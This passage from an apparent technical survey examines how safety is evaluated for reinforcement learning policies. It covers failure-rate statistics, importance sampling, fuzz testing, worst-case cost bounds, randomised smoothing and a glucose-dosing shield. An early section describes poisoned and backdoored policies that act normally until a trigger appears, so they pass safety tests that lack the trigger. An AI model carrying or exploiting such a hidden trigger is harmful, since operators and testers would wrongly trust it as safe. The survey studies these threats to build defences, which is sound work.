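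A certified defence would not need to know which episodes are bad. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu et al., 2025, a different group from the one behind the tempting policies) reports a method that limits the performance loss to 50% with up to 7% of the data poisoned. But the guarantee covers only performance, and a policy's safety cost can rise while its performance stays the same.

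Backdoors are the form of poisoning that ordinary safety tests are least able to find. The policy behaves normally until a trigger appears in its observations, such as a coloured patch in an image. This could happen when a company downloads a trained policy or pays someone else to train it. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNAct*, adapt effectiveness and stealthiness to this case and turn both into pass-or-fail tests:

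- A backdoor is effective if the trigger raises the cost *and* takes it over the cost budget.
- It is stealthy if the trigger does not lower the reward and the cost without the trigger is within budget.

The condition on the cost budget corrects a weakness of the original measure. With a budget of 25, a trigger that raises the small robot's cost from 10 to 20 has an effectiveness of 10 under the original measure, but it fails the new test because the cost stays within the budget. A successful backdoor is stealthy by definition, so it passes any safety test that does not include the trigger. A good score in the nominal environment is therefore no evidence that an agent is free of backdoors, and neither is a good score under random noise unless the noise happens to resemble the trigger.

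## Searching for rare failures

A robot can fail without an attacker, in a situation that arises naturally but so rarely that an ordinary test will probably miss it. Suppose the small robot drives through $n$ random layouts without a violation, which could mean any event the tester chooses, such as an episode over the cost budget. If the true probability of a violation is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean episodes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

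$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The limit is 13.9% for 20 episodes, the number that Chen and colleagues ran per condition. A policy with no failures in such a test could still fail in about one episode out of seven. The limit falls to 5.8% for 50 episodes and 2.3% for the 128 that Tomilin and colleagues used. These limits hold only if the episodes are independent and resemble those the robot will encounter in use. They also apply only to the policy tested, not to others trained from different seeds.

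Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, give the example of a carmaker for whom a single crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million miles of faultless driving. Showing with 95% confidence that crashes happen less than once per 100 million miles would take about 300 million miles without one. In their experiments, a simulated humanoid that had learned to stand fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the humanoid was trained on.

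Measuring the rate precisely takes far longer. The relative error of an estimate from random tests is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of failures seen, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or 11 million episodes for the humanoid.

### Two different aims

A tester may want to know how often a policy fails or how it can fail. Testers who want to find as many distinct failures as possible can concentrate on the situations that look most dangerous. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), random simulation found no failures in a commercial driving planner, while guided searches found rare ones. Engineers can use those failures to improve the planner, but their number alone doesn't show how often it would fail on the road.

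A search for failures can miss some of a system's weaknesses. Many searches converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) point out in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often failures occur by testing dangerous situations more often than they arise and then correcting for this. Let $u(x)$ be the probability of situation $x$ in use and $q(x)$ the probability that the tester selects it. With $F_i$ equal to 1 if test $i$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

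$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,F_i, \qquad w(x) = \frac{u(x)}{q(x)} .$$

Suppose that in 1% of layouts the small robot has to pass through a narrow gap between hazards. The tester suspects that these layouts are dangerous and devotes half of 1,000 tests to them, with these (invented) results:

| Layout | Share in use | Share of tests | Weight | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gap | 1% | 50% | 0.02 | 50 of 500 |
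| Other | 99% | 50% | 1.98 | 0 of 500 |

The robot failed in 5% of the tests, but the estimated failure rate in use is (50 × 0.02) / 1,000, or 0.1%. A thousand random layouts would have included only about ten narrow gaps and would probably have produced one failure or none.

However, the estimate depends heavily on the layouts that the tester assumed were easy. A single failure in those layouts would have nearly tripled the estimate, to 0.3%. By the rule for clean episodes, 500 tests without a failure show only that the robot fails in less than about 0.6% of them, so the overall rate could be as high as 0.7%.

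The same results can also give a forecast for a changed building without any new runs. If 5% of the new layouts have narrow gaps, their weight rises to 0.1 and the estimate to 0.5%. But this works only when situations covered by the tests become more or less common, so reweighting cannot account for a slippery floor if no test included one.

The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every possible failure some chance of selection, but it may be very imprecise. If the tester rarely selects a failure that is fairly common in use, that failure gets a very large weight when it does appear. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, warn that the variance can be infinite even when the tests cover all the failures. One remedy is to mix in ordinary random tests. If they make up half the total, no weight can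 exceed 2. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a mixture with bounded weights to derive a confidence limit on the failure probability.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

In most tasks, nobody can sort situations into easy and dangerous ones by hand. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network, the failure predictor, to estimate the probability $f(x)$ that an agent fails from a given starting condition $x$. The finished agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the predictor learned from the failures of earlier, weaker versions, already recorded during training.

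To find a failure, the search drew 1,000 or 10,000 random starting conditions, ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. To estimate the failure rate, a second procedure accepted each random starting condition $x$ with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, where $f(x)$ is the predicted risk, and weighted each result by the inverse of that probability. If the predictor is accurate, the square root gives the estimate the lowest variance. For example, a start with a predicted risk of 4% has a 20% chance of acceptance, and one with a predicted risk of 0.01% has a 1% chance, so a failure from the second start counts 20 times as much as one from the first.

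They tested this on a simulated racing car, which fails if it hits a wall, and on the humanoid. The search figures are medians over five agents, and the estimation figures are for estimates that fall within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| Episodes needed | Racing car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, random tests | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| To find one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
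| To estimate the rate, random tests | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| To estimate the rate, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed for search by median factors of 198 and 3,100, but the number needed for estimation by only 14 and 34. A search can stop after finding one failure of any kind, whereas a reliable estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

They also used the predictor to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid saved during training. In random tests, 36 of the 50 never fell, so the tests couldn't rank those 36. The version they chose using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one they chose using random tests. The failure rate did not fall steadily during training, so the final version was not necessarily the safest.

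The method relies on the finished agent failing in much the same ways as its weaker versions did. If it has acquired a new weakness, the predictor may steer the tests away from it, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest running ordinary random tests in parallel, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

### Disturbances at every step

The failure predictor controls only how an episode starts, but many failures develop from a sequence of events, such as another car speeding up at the wrong moment. The method in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021; not the group behind the 2022 survey) therefore controls the disturbance at every step. It learns the probability of failure from each state and favours disturbances that lead to riskier states. It then corrects the estimate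 by giving each step a weight and multiplying the weights together.

In a small grid world with a failure rate of about 0.4%, the method's estimate settled after 552 episodes, compared with 19,306 for random testing. In a harder test, a car turning left across traffic crashed 1.7 times per million episodes. The method needed about 1,000 episodes. The reported figure for random testing, 1,762,193, is the number of episodes needed for a 95% chance of seeing one crash, so the two are not directly comparable. Over five runs, the method's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.88 per million, which is larger than the true rate, so they indicate that crashes are very rare but do not measure the rate precisely.

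The cross-entropy method, a competing approach, generated crashes more often at this junction but estimated their probability as almost zero. It did the same in an easier version where the true crash rate was 6.3%. Xu and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on only some of the ways to crash. Its estimates barely varied between runs, so comparing repeated runs would not have exposed the error.

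Delecki and colleagues later estimated failure rates more precisely by training a network to choose each disturbance based on the current state. They tested it on four simulated systems that fail 2 to 7 times per 100,000 episodes. With 50,000 episodes per estimate, the average error was 6 to 18% of the true rate, compared with 28 to 81% for random testing. The 6% error was for a pendulum whose "true" rate is itself uncertain by about 7%, because it came from only about 196 failures in ten million random episodes.

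A search that misses a type of failure can underestimate the failure rate. The pendulum can fall to the left or the right, but the cross-entropy method found falls in only one direction, and its estimate was 54% too low.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends importance sampling to failures caused by an agent's own random choices and tests the method on events as rare as one in a billion.

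### Fuzz testing

Fuzz testing comes from software engineering, where testers feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. For a reinforcement learning agent, an input is usually a starting configuration, such as the shape of the ground or the positions of other cars. Many fuzzers begin with a set of configurations, called seeds, and repeatedly make small changes to them.

Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared random testing with five fuzzers:

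- MDPFuzz changes seeds quickly, with light guidance towards areas prone to crashes.
- CureFuzz favours situations that are new to it.
- G-Model generates unusual situations with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a test early if it resembles previous ones.
- QDFuzz looks for crashes in which the agent behaves differently.

The agents had to drive an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), walk on two legs over rough ground (BipedalWalker) and drive through a simulated city (CARLA). They failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of 1,000 random tests, respectively. A "crash" includes failing to reach the hilltop or the destination in time, so only some crashes are safety failures. The table shows the number of distinct crashes, averaged over five 12-hour runs, and in brackets the share of tests that produced one.

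| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.19%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.33%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.92%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.81%) |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.02%) |

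Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks because choosing tests at random takes no time. On the walker, it ran 444,764 tests, compared with 7,413 for SeqDivFuzz. It came fourth on CARLA, where each test is slow and has dozens of adjustable settings. MDPFuzz's lead on CARLA is uncertain because its count had a standard deviation of 55% of the mean.

A fuzzer's design can also limit how many crashes it finds. On the walker, CureFuzz started with 1,000 seeds and found exactly 1,000 crashes in every run, so it probably discards each seed after one crash.

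### Measuring diversity and efficiency

Kang and colleagues count two crashes as distinct if either the starting seed or the path that follows is different. This rule is lenient and can count nearly identical crashes separately, so they also group similar crashes into clusters. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the starting configurations, and output diversity is the number among the agent's movements. The clustering method compares clusters with one another, so the lowest possible score is probably 2.0.

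| Method | BipedalWalker, input | BipedalWalker, output | CARLA, input | CARLA, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.0 | 15.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 2.0 | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 8.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 2.0 | 16.4 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

On CARLA, MDPFuzz found the most crashes but had the lowest output diversity. SeqDivFuzz's scores on the walker also show that varied starting conditions don't guarantee varied failures. On MountainCar, every method had an output diversity of 2.0. The methods rarely found crashes from the same seeds, so combining several should give broader coverage.

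One measure of efficiency is the area under the curve of crashes found over time, which rewards early discoveries. On the walker, MDPFuzz scored 77,815, QDFuzz 54,275 and random testing 48,439. QDFuzz found fewer crashes in total than random testing but scored higher because it found more of them early.

Another measure is the number of mutations, or small changes, needed per crash. On MountainCar, this was about one for MDPFuzz and nearly 1,000 for G-Model. But MDPFuzz ran about 76 tests for each crash it found, so the measure evidently leaves out many unsuccessful tests and is a poor guide to the total amount of testing required.

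### Checking that a test is solvable

A search for crashes, like an altered simulator, can produce tests that no policy could pass. Kang and colleagues therefore count a crash only if a second, independently trained policy passes the same test. These second policies failed 0%, 0% and 2.5% of random tests on the three tasks.

The check provides good evidence that a counted crash was avoidable, but it discards some real failures. If both policies misjudge a cyclist in the same way, the check discards the test even though a better driver would have avoided the crash. Given the 2.5% failure rate on CARLA, the check could remove up to about a third of the crashes found by random testing, and a larger share of those found by a guided search, which seeks out difficult cases.

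Counting only avoidable crashes misses some differences in safety between policies. If a car cannot avoid a collision, it can still brake to make the impact less severe, and a policy that accelerates instead is more dangerous.

Uesato and colleagues instead ensured in advance that the tests were solvable, by taking the humanoid's starting poses from episodes in which another agent had stayed upright. This excludes poses from which recovery is impossible, but also any recoverable pose that the other agent never reached.

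### Retraining on the crashes

Kang and colleagues retrained the walker on the crashes that each method had found and then ran the same method again. With QDFuzz, the number of crashes fell by 41.5%, from 2,418 to 1,414. The reductions were 19.5% for MDPFuzz, 14.1% for G-Model, 11.8% for SeqDivFuzz, 8.1% for random testing and zero for CureFuzz. (The initial counts are lower than in the main comparison, so they apparently come from separate runs.)

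Finding fewer crashes with the same search does not show that the walker became safer. After the walker was retrained on the crashes QDFuzz found, random testing found 15% more crashes than before and MDPFuzz found 31% more. On the original 1,000 random tests, the failure rate rose from 1.6% to 1.9%. The retrained walker passed 12 of the 16 tests it had originally failed, but it failed 15 that it had previously passed.

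SeqDivFuzz found the fewest crashes on the walker, but they were the most useful for retraining. After retraining on them, all six methods found fewer crashes, with reductions of between 2% and 79.5%, but the failure rate on the 1,000 random tests stayed at 1.6%.

### Why a crash count is not a failure rate

In the fuzzing results, the crash count depended strongly on the search. For the same walker, different searches found between 97 and 11,945 crashes, and the share of tests that ended in a crash ranged from 1.04% to 5.56%. Only the share from random testing, 1.81%, estimates a failure rate. That estimate applies to the simulator's own mix of starting conditions and excludes the crashes that the solvability check removed.

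He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, report a failure count and a corrected failure rate for a simulated four-legged robot. They used a risk model to place bumps and dips where the robot was likely to fail. The original policy failed at least 681 of these 119,920 tests, or 0.57%. After weighting to correct for this placement, its estimated failure rate in ordinary episodes was 0.036%. Using the raw count would have overstated the rate at least 16-fold.

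He and colleagues used the same risk model to choose training data, decide when a specialist policy should take over, and select the tests. If the model misses a type of failure, training may not correct it and the tests may rarely include it. A small share of the tests is random, so such failures aren't excluded altogether, but a sample could easily contain none.

Unequal weights also reduce the information in a set of trials. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted trials that would be about as informative. It was only 12.4 for 50 trials that He and colleagues ran on a physical robot arm.

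Correcting a count in this way requires knowing how likely the search was to select each test. Fuzzers that repeatedly modify earlier tests usually can't provide this probability, so their users need a separate set of random or importance-sampled tests to estimate a failure rate. That set must also be large enough to detect a change in the rate. The retrained walker failed 19 of 1,000 tests, compared with 16 before retraining, but these counts are too small to show whether its failure rate rose or fell.

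## Mathematical bounds on cost under shift and attack

Attacks and failure searches can show that a policy is unsafe, but they can miss worse failures. A mathematical bound gives an upper limit on the policy's cost in every environment within a stated range, or under every attack within a stated perturbation budget. This limit is guaranteed only if the bound's assumptions hold, and it may be too high to show that the policy stays within its cost budget.

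### Worst-case cost

For changes in dynamics, the stated range is the uncertainty set, $\mathcal U$, and each member $P$ is one possible version of the dynamics. The worst-case cost of a policy is its expected cost return in the most harmful member, as *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) defines it. The robust CMDP puts this quantity in the constraint:

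$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal U} J_R(\pi,P)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{P\in\mathcal U} J_C(\pi,P)\le d .$$

*Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) combined uncertain dynamics with a cost budget. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) writes the constraint as a lower bound on worst-case utility rather than a limit on cost. The problem involves two separate worst cases because the environment with the lowest reward is not necessarily the one with the highest cost.

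A model with two states shows how little the dynamics have to change. At each step the small robot is either in the clear or in a hazard. It enters a hazard with probability $p$ and leaves one with probability $q$. If it starts in the clear, its expected number of steps in hazards over an episode of $T$ steps is approximately

$$J_C \approx \frac{p}{p+q}\Big(T-\frac{1}{p+q}\Big).$$

Suppose $p$ is 1.2% and $q$ is 50% on the normal floor. Over 1,000 steps the expected cost is 23.4, which meets a budget of 25. On a slightly more slippery floor, $p$ rises to 1.4%, or one extra entry for every 500 safe steps. The expected cost rises to 27.2, so the same policy exceeds the budget.

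### The size and shape of the set

Whether this policy passes depends on which floors the tester includes. If $p$ can lie anywhere between 1.15 and 1.25%, the worst-case cost is 24.3 and the policy passes, but it fails if the range is widened to 1.0–1.4%. A worst-case cost therefore means little unless the tester also reports the set of floors it covers.

The shape of the set matters as much as its size. Suppose $q$ is uncertain too, between 40 and 60%:

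| Chance of entering a hazard, $p$ | Chance of leaving it, $q$ | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 50% | 23.4 |
| 1.4% | 60% | 22.8 |
| 1.0% | 40% | 24.3 |
| 1.4% | 40% | 33.7 |

If every combination of the two numbers is possible, the worst case is 33.7. But grip alone may determine both numbers, because a robot on a slippery floor slides into hazards more often and out of them sooner. In that case, the possible floors lie on a line between the second and third rows, the worst case is 24.3, and the policy passes.

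A set that allows every combination of transition probabilities across states and actions is called rectangular. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020) explains that the worst transition probabilities in such a set can vary independently for every state and action, and even from one time step to the next. The 2022 survey by Xu and colleagues describes coupled sets, which link the transitions in different states and so give less pessimistic answers.

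Rectangular sets remain popular because they make the worst case much easier to compute. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that for a general set, even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a network of points contains a round trip that visits each point exactly once. Each point becomes a state, each link becomes a possible transition, and the agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it is at the starting point. The worst environment keeps the agent away from that point for as long as possible. The return falls to its theoretical minimum exactly when the round trip exists, so a method that could always find the worst case could also solve the round-trip problem. The same proof applies to cost if each step spent away from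 the starting point has a cost of 1.

The worst-case cost also depends on whether the environment stays fixed during an episode. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state and another to a bad one, but the agent does not know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random each time, while one that remembers its first result makes at most one mistake. A rectangular set removes that advantage by letting which action is good change at every step, so it can badly overstate the cost of a policy that adapts.

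Testers often define the set as all dynamics within some distance of the simulator's. Xu and colleagues list several distance measures, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the Wasserstein distance. The choice matters for safety because the usual KL set excludes all events to which the simulator gives zero probability, including failures.

Another option is to limit how likely the bad environments are. The survey calls this a distributionally robust formulation. If the slippery floor with $p$ at 1.4% occurs on at most one day in ten, and the floor is normal otherwise, the worst average cost is 23.8. This average is within budget, but the robot still exceeds the budget on slippery days.

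### Liu and colleagues' bounds on attacks

For false observations, Liu and colleagues, who designed the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks, also derive bounds on cost that don't require running an attack. These bounds depend on how smoothly the policy responds to its observations. They use total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of actions. A policy has smoothness constant $L$ if the total variation distance between its action distributions at any two observations is at most $L$ times the distance between those observations. With $L=1$ and a perturbation budget of 0.05, an attacker can raise the probability of any set of actions by at most five percentage points.

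If the attacker alters the observation only once, in state $s$, the bound is

$$\text{added cost}\ \le\ 2L\varepsilon\Big(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

- $2L\varepsilon$ limits the total change in the action probabilities, added up over all actions.
- $p_s C_m$ limits the immediate cost. $C_m$ is the highest cost of a single step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next.
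- $\gamma C_m/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted cost if every later step is as costly as possible.

If the attacker alters every observation, and the policy meets its budget $d$ without an attack, the bound becomes

$$J_C(\pi\circ\nu)\ \le\ d+2L\varepsilon C_m\Big(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big)\Big(\max_s p_s+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The last bracket, multiplied by $2L\varepsilon C_m$, is the one-step bound for the most vulnerable state. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ sums this bound over the discounted steps of the episode. The other term in the first bracket accounts for the attack leading the robot into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

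The next table gives the added term for a discount of 0.99, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, a maximum step cost of 1 and a maximum probability of 0.1 of entering an unsafe state.

| Smoothness constant $L$ | Largest shift in action probability | Added cost in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | about 20,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.5% | 295 |
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 98.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.05% | 11.9 |

Discounted cost cannot exceed 100 here, the total when every step costs 1, so the bound gives no information for $L=1$. An algebra error also makes the bound looser than necessary, since the steps of the proof support a 2 where the published formula has a 4. Correcting it lowers the first figure only to about 10,800.

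The bound is informative only for policies whose actions barely change with their observations. Suppose the robot's policy adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a single steering command. For $L=0.01$, the command can change by only about 0.0025 for each unit of change in the observation, so the robot would hardly steer around a hazard. A deterministic policy has no finite $L$ unless it ignores its observations.

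For a very smooth policy, a tester can tighten the bound by replacing $d$ with the measured discounted cost, because the proof limits how far an attack can raise the cost above that value. If the policy's normal discounted cost is 5 and $L$ is 0.01, no attack within the perturbation budget can raise the cost above 16.9.

The bound is a poor score for comparing policies. Within one task, only $L$ and the probability of entering an unsafe state differ between policies. Cutting that probability from 0.1 to zero lowers the added cost by only 0.1%, although Liu and colleagues take the probability term as a reason for policies to stay away from unsafe states. Ranking policies by the bound would therefore amount to ranking them by smoothness.

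### Estimating the worst case step by step

A tighter approach follows the consequences of an attack through the task, instead of assuming that every later step is a disaster. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, do this with a worst-case cost operator:

$$(\Gamma Q)(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'\in\Omega(s')}Q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ estimates the cost still to come after action $a$ in state $s$. $\Omega(s')$ is the set of actions the policy could choose if an attacker altered its observation of the next state within the perturbation budget. The operator adds the present cost to the worst cost the attacker could cause from the next step on. Each application shrinks the error in the estimate by at least a factor of $\gamma$, so repeated application converges to the policy's worst-case cost. Liu and colleagues earlier defined a similar operator that searches over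 false observations instead of actions.

With exact calculations, this would give the true maximum cost, which a greedy attack can miss. In practice, a neural network learns $Q$ from samples, so the result is an estimate rather than a bound. The paper is also inconsistent, because the operator takes a maximum over the attacker's options while the training formula and the convergence proof take a minimum. If the training formula were used as written, the network would learn the lowest cost that an attacker could cause. The proof works equally well with a maximum, but the choice matters in training, and only the software could show which version produced the results.

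Xu, Yao and colleagues are mainly concerned with attacks that build up gradually, such as a false position signal that drifts further from the truth. If $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation at step $t$, they require

$$\|\delta_t-\delta_{t-1}\|\le\bar\varepsilon_t,\qquad \bar\varepsilon_t=\bar\varepsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|\delta_{t-1}\| .$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a starting limit of 0.01, for example, the change can grow to 0.01, then 0.021, then 0.034, but an overall perturbation budget still applies. The training method, TCRL, constrains the worst-case cost estimate and adds two constraints that make the reward sequence harder for an attacker to exploit.

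They compared it with an ordinary Lagrangian policy and with one trained under the maximum-cost attack, using 50 episodes and ten seeds. The table gives mean costs for simulated balls and cars.

| Task | Time-linked attack: ordinary | Time-linked attack: trained under maximum-cost | Time-linked attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: trained under maximum-cost | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
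| Ball-Circle | 75.44 | 25.32 | 3.84 | 8.58 | 15.56 |
| Ball-Run | 241.54 | 29.32 | 1.56 | 4.58 | 6.62 |
| Car-Circle | 2.72 | 2.80 | 2.38 | 2.74 | 7.58 |
| Car-Run | 30.78 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

TCRL had the lowest cost under the time-linked attack in all four tasks, but the policy trained under the maximum-cost attack did better than TCRL against the maximum-cost attack in all four. When compared by their highest cost under any of the attacks, including random noise and the action-difference attack, TCRL did better in the two ball tasks and worse in the two car tasks. Its nominal reward was also 7 to 17% lower than the ordinary policy's.

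The worst-case estimate seems to contribute to safety. When Xu, Yao and colleagues removed it, cost under the time-linked attack rose in every task, for example from 1.56 to 27.60 in Ball-Run. Their headline figure, a reduction of up to 190.77 times, is less informative because it compares TCRL's cost of 0.18 in Car-Run with 34.52 for a policy trained with random noise. The policy trained under the maximum-cost attack had a cost of only 0.36 in that task.

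The time-linked attack is not a reliable worst case either. An attacker free to choose any change within the budget could copy every time-linked attack, so the true maximum-cost attack must produce at least as high a cost. In practice, the approximate maximum-cost attack raised the ordinary policy's cost to 10.59 in Ball-Run, while the time-linked attack raised it to 241.54. In Car-Circle, the cost was 25.58 under the maximum-cost attack and 2.72 under the time-linked one. The time-linked attack is also meant to reduce reward, but in Car-Run it raised TCRL's reward by 18%, which weakens the evidence from TCRL's low cost.

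### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that does not depend on finding the strongest attack. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) summarises, the basic technique adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common output. If one output is common enough, no change to the input shorter than a "certified radius" can alter the result. For example, if the robot chooses "turn left" for 90% of noisy observations, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, no change to the observation shorter than 0.128 can alter its smoothed choice.

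That certificate covers a single action, not later steps, and it does not show that turning left is safe. Xu, Yao and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that certify individual actions by bounding their estimated value, because an action that looks safe now may lead to a more vulnerable state.

Other certificates cover whole episodes but bound reward rather than cost. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds noise to every observation and derives a lower limit on the expected total reward under attack. *CROP* (2021) gives lower limits on the mean total reward, a chosen percentile of it, or the total in any attacked episode. The certified defence against poisoned data described earlier also covers only performance. None of these guarantees rules out the most dangerous attacks on a safe policy. The maximum-reward attack on Car-Run raised both reward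 and cost, so any lower limit on reward would still have held.

The argument behind policy smoothing also works for cost. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot exceeds its cost budget with the added noise alone, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the noise. $B$ is the attacker's total budget for the episode, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

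$$\Pr(\text{over budget under attack})\ \le\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+B/\sigma\big).$$

If 300 noisy episodes all stay within budget, $p$ is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For $\sigma=0.2$ and $B=0.2$, the certificate then means that no attack of total size $B$ can push the robot over budget in more than 9.2% of episodes.

However, an attacker who changes a single lidar reading by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps uses a total of about 1.6, which raises the limit to almost 100%. More noise would lower the limit again, but the robot would have trouble detecting the hazards. The certificate also applies only while the noise is on, and noise alone can be harmful, as the random attack on Car-Run showed.

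### The theorem behind the diabetes shield

A guarantee can also cover the filter around a policy instead of the policy itself. The shield that Kwon and colleagues built for diabetes management permits an action only if its glucose forecast stays above the clinical limit of 70 mg/dL by some margin $m$. With $\hat g_\tau$ for forecast glucose and $g_\tau$ for actual glucose over the next two hours, the theorem is

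$$\Pr\Big(\max_\tau(\hat g_\tau-g_\tau)\le m\Big)\ge 1-\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Pr\Big(\min_\tau g_\tau\ge 70\Big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every permitted action. The proof is a subtraction. With a margin of 10, a permitted action has a forecast of at least 80 throughout. If the forecast is never more than 10 too high, actual glucose never falls below 70. The same argument works in reverse for high glucose.

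The theorem holds for any policy, whether the agent is well trained or not. But it requires accurate forecasts, and forecasts can be less accurate for a new patient. Kwon and colleagues found average errors above the margin of 10 in five of the nine groups of unseen patients, with the largest in children with type 1 diabetes. These averages include underestimates, which cannot hide a coming low. Even so, a margin of 10 is unlikely to cover most of the errors in those children. Applying the theorem requires the share of two-hour forecasts that are more than 10 too high at any point, which the paper does not report.

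The guarantee also has gaps when the forecasts are good:

- The shield makes a flagged action less likely but does not block it. With the mildest penalty, an action that the policy would have chosen 90% of the time, with one safe alternative, still has a 5.7% chance.
- When glucose is between 60 and 80, the shield switches off the forecast check to avoid overreacting, so the theorem gives no protection close to the limit.
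- The guarantee covers two hours at a time. A week contains 84 such periods, so a 95% guarantee for each is compatible with about four lows a week.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to measure the margin from past forecasts. A tester records the largest overestimate in each of 99 past forecasts, sorts these 99 values and uses the 95th smallest as the margin. If the next forecast comes from the same conditions, its largest overestimate has at least a 95% probability of staying within the margin.

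A new patient breaks the condition that the next forecast resembles the earlier ones. Kwon and colleagues note that existing shields based on conformal prediction reduce violations under fixed dynamics, but that their formal guarantees often do not hold when the dynamics shift. Remeasuring the errors on the new patient would help, but covering 99 separate two-hour periods takes more than eight days, during which the patient has no such guarantee.

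Adaptive conformal prediction widens the margin after each miss and narrows it after each success. This keeps the long-run share of misses close to the target even if conditions change. It does not limit the misses in any particular period, so many of them could come in the first days with a new patient.

A guarantee for those first days requires an assumption about the size of the shift. If the distribution of forecast errors moves by at most 0.1 in total variation distance, a 95% guarantee becomes an 85% guarantee. The tester therefore has to choose an uncertainty set again, this time for the forecasting model's errors.

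Conformal guarantees also hold only on average across situations, whereas the shield theorem requires reliable forecasts in each one. Suppose 5% of forecasts are far too high and all of them come after exercise. The 95% average guarantee still holds, but the shield could permit a dangerous dose after every workout.

A wider margin would cover larger errors, but the shield would permit fewer actions. With a margin of 30 at each end of the healthy range of 70 to 180, the forecast would have to stay between 100 and 150 for two hours. With any margin above 55, the shield would flag every action.

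## Tests on physical robots and their safety monitors

A test on a physical robot, unlike a mathematical bound, doesn't depend on assumptions about how the environment behaves. Real floors, motors and sensors differ from simulated ones in ways that no tester chose, including effects the simulator's builders left out. These tests are still uncommon. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which runs its own policies on a humanoid robot and a small drone, lists the lack of hardware validation as a gap in the field.

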